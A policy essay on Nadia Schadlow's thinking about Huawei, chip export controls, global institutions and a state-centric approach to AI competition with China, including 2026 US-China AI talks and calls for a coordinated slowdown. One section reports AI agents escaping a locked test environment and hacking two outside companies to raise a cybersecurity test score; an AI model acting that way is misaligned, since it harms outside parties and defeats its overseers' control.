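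The main restrictions on Huawei came after Schadlow left the White House in April 2018. That August, Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which required American firms to get a license to sell to it. In 2020, the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. These measures fit her argument about dependence, but they do not show what she thought of them. Her 2024 essay mentions neither Huawei nor 5G.

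Her closest comment came at the 2025 panel, where she said China has a concept for using digital infrastructure to drive development around the world, "and I don't think we do." This points to a weakness in a policy made only of bans. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia that wants a mobile network or a data center still needs an affordable supplier after the United States warns it about Huawei.

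### What Schadlow has said about chip controls

Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. Schadlow has said little publicly about these controls, too little to assume that she supports them.

In her 2024 essay, Schadlow complains that "Cold War–era export-control regimes" slow arms sales and get in the way of cooperation with allies. This doesn't establish her view on chip controls, since someone could want looser rules for allies and tighter ones for China.

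The 2025 panel adds little about Schadlow's view of chip controls. Doshi firmly defends them, and she said, "I agree with everything that Rush has said," but she was replying to his opening remarks about manufacturing, medicines and allies, before he had discussed chips. An audience member later asked them both how the United States could compete once China began exporting its own AI chips and data centers. Schadlow chose to answer another question, about why past reforms had failed, and then added only the remark about digital infrastructure.

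Her wider argument also leaves open whether Washington should sell China somewhat weaker chips or none. If dependence gives the supplier leverage, Washington might want Chinese companies to rely on American chips so that it could threaten to cut them off. But a Chinese official who reasons as she does would see that reliance as a danger and spend heavily to end it, and the chips would help China in the meantime.

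### Do the controls slow China down?

At the Hudson Institute panel, Doshi argued that computing power is the one area where the United States has a singular advantage, and that it is also the most critical input to AI. He said China cannot make the leading chips at scale and still relies largely on American equipment to make less advanced ones. He cited a US government estimate that China could produce only about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, fewer than one very large American data center might hold. He added that China already makes many of the world's phones and laptops and has good open-source models. If it could also buy American chips to run those models, he expected it to dominate global AI applications before its own chip factories caught up.

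The opposing case is that the restrictions pushed China to do without American suppliers. DiPippo said that China's drive for self-reliance had been "in overdrive" for five or six years, in response to the first Trump administration's trade war and especially its measures against Huawei and ZTE, another telecom company. Until then, self-reliance had mainly been a goal of the central government, but local governments and private firms went along with it once they saw that Washington could cut them off.

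These accounts are compatible, because a restriction can hold a country back for several years while giving it a reason to catch up. DiPippo himself said that China is short of computing power, and he thought this was part of the reason its AI plan emphasizes spreading good-enough systems widely over having the best one. His evidence about China's motive comes mostly from the measures against Huawei and ZTE, which preceded the AI chip controls. It supports the view that the early shock accelerated China's efforts, but it doesn't show that lifting the controls now would slow those efforts. Doshi observed that Xi Jinping doesn't want to depend on American chips in any case.

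Doshi's production estimate is the best evidence on his side, though it dates from 2025 and he expected the number to rise. He said he would be wrong if China learned to make equivalent chips at scale, so his view can at least be tested. His point that American chip companies had grown about tenfold in market value since the controls began is weaker. It shows that the companies could bear the cost of the controls, but it doesn't measure the effect on China.

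Johnson doubted that the best chips would decide the contest. He said that hundreds of staff and suppliers of a Chinese consumer goods maker were using DeepSeek's models in shared chat groups to compare machines and shifts. He said a factory will choose Huawei's chips for work like that because they are cheaper and easier to use. If he is right, the controls protect an American lead in the most demanding uses of AI while China gains ground in ordinary ones. Schadlow sees America's problem as adoption and scale, so she would probably take this argument seriously, though she did not connect that problem to the controls.

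### Reversals, smuggling and rented chips

Washington has applied the controls inconsistently, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to stay within the limits on sales to China. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped those sales by requiring a license. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, which supports Doshi's reading of Xi.

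In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 to consider applications case by case. A payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce what a chip can do in a Chinese data center, so the arrangement is hard to defend on security grounds unless the sales themselves are harmless or useful.

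Smuggling weakens the controls further, though buyers' willingness to take the risk suggests that legal Chinese alternatives do not yet meet their needs. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s.

A Chinese company can also use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on a data center in Malaysia, sending its data there and downloading the finished model. Rules written for shipped goods do not easily cover such remote access. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models. Two years later, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Such rules require cloud companies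 to find out who their customers really are, which is difficult when a customer rents through a subsidiary in a third country.

### How far does national security stretch?

Chip controls and tariffs both rest on claims of national security, which almost any industry can make. A steelmaker that wants protection from cheaper imports, for example, has an incentive to argue that warships depend on its steel. Brookings (2025) warned that national security has become "a catchall" for fears ranging from supply interruptions to cyber threats, which leaves officials unable to set priorities. Davis adds that heavy reliance on industrial policy encourages business leaders to seek favors from the government.

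Schadlow's 2024 list of strategic sectors is open to this objection. It includes steel and aluminum, semiconductors, electric vehicles, batteries, critical minerals, solar cells, port cranes and medical products. In the battery report, she and her coauthors justified support for electric vehicles partly because the car industry makes up about 3 percent of the US economy, and partly because the vehicles could power drones and communications on the battlefield. The military use is real, but it would be a better reason to secure batteries for the armed forces than to protect the whole car market.

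Brookings proposes a narrower test for civilian goods. A supply chain would count if a hostile foreign power could directly endanger many American lives or the functioning of society by interrupting it. Antibiotics probably pass, since Doshi told the panel that much of the material for them comes from China. Solar cells probably fail, because installed panels keep working when imports stop. Port cranes also keep working, and the fear that someone could tamper with their software is a reason to inspect them more than to impose a tariff.

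Schadlow has part of an answer. She asks how much is enough, a question protected industries would rather avoid, and in her work on the Defense Production Act she wanted each project to meet a defined military need. She has not applied a similar test to her list of sectors. DiPippo suggested a starting point for estimating how much is enough. Between 70 and 75 percent of China's manufacturing output stays in China, and only part of the rest goes to the United States, so Americans would have to replace only a small fraction of China's output to be secure. He said the United States does not need to match China's steel production because it never had a construction boom like China's.

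## States, global institutions and the warning of an AI arms race

Schadlow wants to bring production home, and she has a low opinion of the international order under which so much of it moved abroad. In *The End of American Illusion* (2020), an essay for Foreign Affairs, she wrote that most American policymakers since the Cold War had "seen the world as they wish it were," and she credited Trump with not sharing their illusions. In March 2021 she adapted the essay for the US Army War College's quarterly as *Charting a Different Course*, addressing it as advice to Joe Biden's new administration.

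### Four illusions

Schadlow starts with liberal convergence, the expectation that other countries would gradually become liberal democracies. American officials supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 because they expected trade to make Chinese citizens richer and prosperity to bring political freedom. Schadlow answers that the Chinese Communist Party "never intended to play by the West's rules." It held down China's exchange rate, favored state-owned companies, put up regulatory barriers against foreign ones, and used the resulting growth to strengthen its military. She is right about the result, but her claim about intentions is harder to establish, because a party whose plans changed could have done the same things.

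Washington also expected international organizations to take on the major problems. The United Nations authorized 20 peacekeeping missions between 1989 and 1994, more than in the previous four decades. By 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO), which governments had created to stop infectious disease, was issuing warnings about food safety, cell phones and air quality. Schadlow argues that this wider role left the WHO too stretched to handle a real crisis, and that its defense of China's response to COVID-19 showed how far Beijing had co-opted it.

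Schadlow argues that economic interdependence left Americans exposed. Advocates of free trade had promised that better service jobs would replace lost factory jobs, but some people did very well while others did badly. Kritik Bakis' *How Geopolitics Overran Globalization* (2026) similarly argues that globalization's "devastating effects" on jobs helped to destabilize many democracies. Schadlow is less careful about China's gains. She puts the damage from forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft at over $1.2 trillion since 2013, but the only source she cites there is an article from 2012.

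Another illusion concerns digital technology, which she says has eroded the US military's advantages. American forces depend on satellites that China and Russia can now attack, and on software with flaws that an enemy can exploit. She quotes an Air Force chief of staff who called the F-35 fighter "a computer that happens to fly." An enemy who hacked it might not need to shoot it down. Slow purchasing makes the problem worse. For example, more than 20 years passed between the first plans for the F-35 and its first operational combat squadron.

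The premise about institutions is the weakest of these. Schadlow shows that the UN and the WHO took on too much, but to show that they did nothing to temper rivalry, she would have to consider how governments would have behaved without them. *Global Health at a Crossroads*, from APARC, a research center at Stanford University, describes the WHO as the only neutral platform on which 194 member states can cooperate against pandemics. The WHO has since been cutting about a quarter of its staff, according to the World Health Summit's *“America First” Global Health Strategy*, which warns that such cuts are eroding the world's ability to detect new pathogens. If Schadlow's complaint is that the WHO lacked the capacity for its main job, shrinking it is unlikely to fix that.

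*Present at the Disruption* (Haass, 2020), published in the same issue of Foreign Affairs, made the broader objection that Trump had inherited a valuable system and tried to repeal it "without offering a substitute." Schadlow does offer a substitute, in the form of "mission-driven coalitions" of industrialized democracies that would build spare supply chains, pay for research and cooperate on security. She would open them only to countries that share American interests and values, which leaves out China.

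### Only states

In February 2026, Schadlow expanded the point about institutions into a general theory in *The Globalist Delusion*, which describes "a clash of two operating systems." On the "global-first" approach, the most pressing problems need global institutions and multilateral rules. On the state-centric approach, which she prefers, legitimate authority comes from the nation-state, and results depend on what individual states decide and can do.

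Her main argument is that only states generate problems, because their industries pollute; only states experience them, because their citizens suffer; and only states have the revenue, infrastructure and services to solve them. *The Globalist Delusion* presents this as the coherent claim beneath "Trump's theatrics." She makes the same argument in her own voice in *The limits of global governance*, a companion essay for the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas. She compares the global approach to the passive voice, since talk of a "global problem" hides who caused it and who ought to act.

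The state that causes a problem is often not the one that suffers from it. Bangladesh can build levees, but it can't close another country's coal plants. Schadlow concedes that "carbon floats" but goes straight back to national responsibility. A government that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so a self-interested government may reasonably do very little. Schadlow counts missed targets under the 2015 Paris agreement as a failure of the global-first model, but the agreement is close to the arrangement she recommends, since each government chooses its own target and nobody can force it to comply.

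Iran is her other main case. She writes that years of agreements and inspections failed to stop its nuclear program, and that when deterrence faltered, it was a nation-state that mobilized forces. She leaves out that international inspectors repeatedly reported Iran keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal until the United States withdrew in 2018. By September 2026, ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) called the war with Iran "stalled," so force had not clearly stopped the program either.

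Miles Kahler, in a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, points to a case on the other side, the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, central banks and a revived Group of 20 seemed to be effective tools for collective action. Schadlow could reply that central banks and the Group of 20 are national governments working together, but that is true of nearly every international institution.

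Schadlow thinks international bodies are useful for bringing governments together, sharing information and coordinating. Her model is NATO, in which each member keeps control of its own forces. Gideon Rose (2020), in *World Trump Made*, unfairly summed up her earlier essay as holding that "multilateral cooperation is for suckers."

On April 2, 2026, Schadlow debated the essay with Elizabeth Economy, a China specialist who had advised Biden's commerce secretary. The summary of the Hoover Institution's *US Grand Strategy And The China Factor With Nadia Schadlow* (2026) describes a debate about the limits of multilateral institutions and whether state-centric approaches can outperform them, but it attributes no particular objection to Economy. They also discussed where American leverage over China might be overstated and whether tariffs alone could change China's economic model. They ended by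 agreeing that the United States has consistently failed to produce a diplomatic and development strategy to compete with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. That is awkward for a theory that relies on what states can do, because it needs an explanation of why Washington would manage harder things when it hasn't managed this in more than a decade.

### Does the argument extend to AI?

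Schadlow does not make that extension in these essays. In 2021 she discussed AI as a tool of repression and as a field for investment. She wrote that Huawei had exported AI surveillance tools to 49 countries, but acknowledged that almost every member of the Group of 20, democracies included, uses such technology. She also wanted Congress to fund AI research to counter China's spending. Her 2026 list of supposedly global problems covers security, economic disruption, migration, pandemics and climate change. She never mentions AI in the Engelsberg essay. Any account of what her theory implies about AI accidents or rules for AI is therefore an inference.

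The three-part claim fits AI only roughly. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. The agents had then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both the source of this problem and its victims were companies. Schadlow would presumably say that OpenAI answers to the American government, as a polluting factory does. On that reading, her theory makes Washington responsible for regulating American laboratories and requires no global body. It offers less guidance on what Washington should do if AI agents escape from a Chinese laboratory.

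### The arms-race criticism

In an AI arms race, each state speeds up its AI development because it fears the other, possibly compromising safety. People who warn of such a race mostly criticize AI companies or American policy, and none of those discussed here addresses Schadlow.

They argue mainly that competition gives laboratories an incentive to release models before they finish testing them. Suppose two laboratories each have a new model that needs three more months of testing. If one tests while the other releases, the one that tests loses customers and perhaps its lead, so both release early, even though both would prefer that everyone tested. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws made the same complaint in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), asking the companies to coordinate until progress on safety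 overtakes "the breakneck pace of their race."

Fear of China affects both companies and governments. According to the Hoover Institution's blurb for a November 2026 article, many researchers and policymakers worry about losing control of AI but are reluctant to slow down because they fear that Chinese rivals will race ahead. A government that shares this fear has a reason not to impose the testing that its own companies can't agree on.

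Critics also argue that winning would not protect the winner. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. They called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). An agent that can break into another company's network can break into one abroad just as easily, and a state that is careful with its own systems is still exposed to accidents in a careless state. The July escape is good evidence for the first point. It did much less damage than the critics fear, and OpenAI responded by pausing training, which suggests that competition doesn't rule out all restraint. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said afterward, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

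Another criticism is that "race" misdescribes what China is doing. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that no threshold in AI gives a country a permanent advantage. China's companies mostly aim for models that are good enough, cheap and widely available. Developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and the company MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue by selling access to its models abroad. These strategies are commercial and differ from firm to firm. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds Chinese developers racing "along other axes of progress," and attributes this to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's priorities.

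The strength of this criticism depends on which of those two causes matters more. If Beijing prefers wide adoption, the United States has less reason to fear that China will race to build the most powerful system. If the main cause is the shortage of computing power that DiPippo described, Chinese firms might join that race as soon as they had enough chips. The Cipher Brief piece also lends considerable support to the competition view, since it claims that China is "likely outpacing us" in spreading AI through the economy. Schadlow, who emphasizes adoption and scale, would recognize this as a contest too, but she would probably dislike the piece's remedy, which takes Cold War arms control as its precedent.

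The objection to great-power competition in general is older. One example is Michael Brenes and Van Jackson's *The Rivalry Peril: How Great-Power Competition Threatens Peace and Weakens Democracy* (2025), listed among Brenes's books in the Stimson Center's *New Visions* (2025). Critics of the AI race also warn of a danger that neither rival intends or can contain alone.

### The case for competing

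Schadlow's reply concerns restraint in foreign policy generally. In 2021 she wrote that people who favor restraint "tend to discount the aspirations of other powers" and assume that if the United States holds back, others will too. "But the patterns of history suggest otherwise," she continued, without giving an example. She also denied that accepting competition means "a drive to war," and said it makes diplomacy and economic policy more important.

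Other facts make a stronger case against an American pause than Schadlow does. The Cipher Brief piece puts the American lead in frontier models at two to three months. If American laboratories stopped for six months and Chinese ones carried on at the same speed, China would come out at least three months ahead. China has the people to carry on. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports a ranking that shows more elite AI researchers now working in China than in the United States. The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but it may. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation." Distillation means training one model on the output of another. If Chinese firms learn a lot this way, an American pause would slow them too, though nobody has shown by how much.

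Limits on AI would also be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but from the outside, a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one serving videos, so either government could sign a limit and secretly ignore it. Schadlow does not make this argument herself, but her view of the Iranian inspections suggests that she would find it convincing.

Both replies work best against a proposal that the United States slow down alone, which the critics discussed here mostly don't make. Favaro and Clark asked for a coordinated slowdown. The critics also agree that verification is a problem and want governments to work on it. Because nobody can check compliance with an agreement today, an agreement is a poor reason to slow down now, but research on verification is worth funding.

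### The events of 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies asked for roughly this on July 28, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them. SiliconANGLE noted that the signers believe the tools for a slowdown do not yet exist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stressed that the signers were preparing for future coordination and had not asked for a slower pace now.

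The statement gives the critics unusually credible support because it comes from people with money and careers at stake in the race, who said they might need help to slow it. But they took their request to Washington, and Schadlow could fairly observe that the companies turned to a nation-state when they wanted somebody with the power to act.

Two months later Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The AI channel could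 matter a great deal if, for example, an agent that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese bank, because Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, observed that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

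At the Washington summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews. They may therefore have had different dangers in mind when they discussed joint AI guardrails in Shenzhen in November.

The critics can cite these talks as evidence that even rivals see a need to discuss AI's risks. The talks are also consistent with Schadlow's position, because the two governments dealt with each other directly, without a global institution, while the competition continued. They fit her 2026 essays better than her 2021 proposal for coalitions of like-minded democracies, which could not have included China.

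Her theory risks covering every international institution, though. If NATO counts as state-based because governments supply its forces, then the agency that inspects nuclear sites could count too, because governments fund it and decide whether to let its inspectors in. She needs a criterion for which institutions count as state-based, and her praise of NATO suggests that members must keep control of their own forces and decide how to use them. An AI inspectorate that could enter American and Chinese data centers without permission would not qualify.

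Schadlow's position would be weaker if Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of powerful models, broke the agreement because neither could check on the other, and then kept to a similar one once independent inspectors could check on both. An American slowdown that China matched without a treaty would also count against her, since she expects rivals to exploit restraint. A serious accident in a third country, outside any bilateral deal, would be harder to interpret. She could say that the country's own government should have prevented it, but that would not help the people it harmed elsewhere. If the two governments checked a limit themselves and kept to it for several years, that would be strong evidence for her view that states can manage the danger without a supranational authority. The talks of 2026 have not yet tested any of this, because neither government has publicly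 accepted a limit that it could break.
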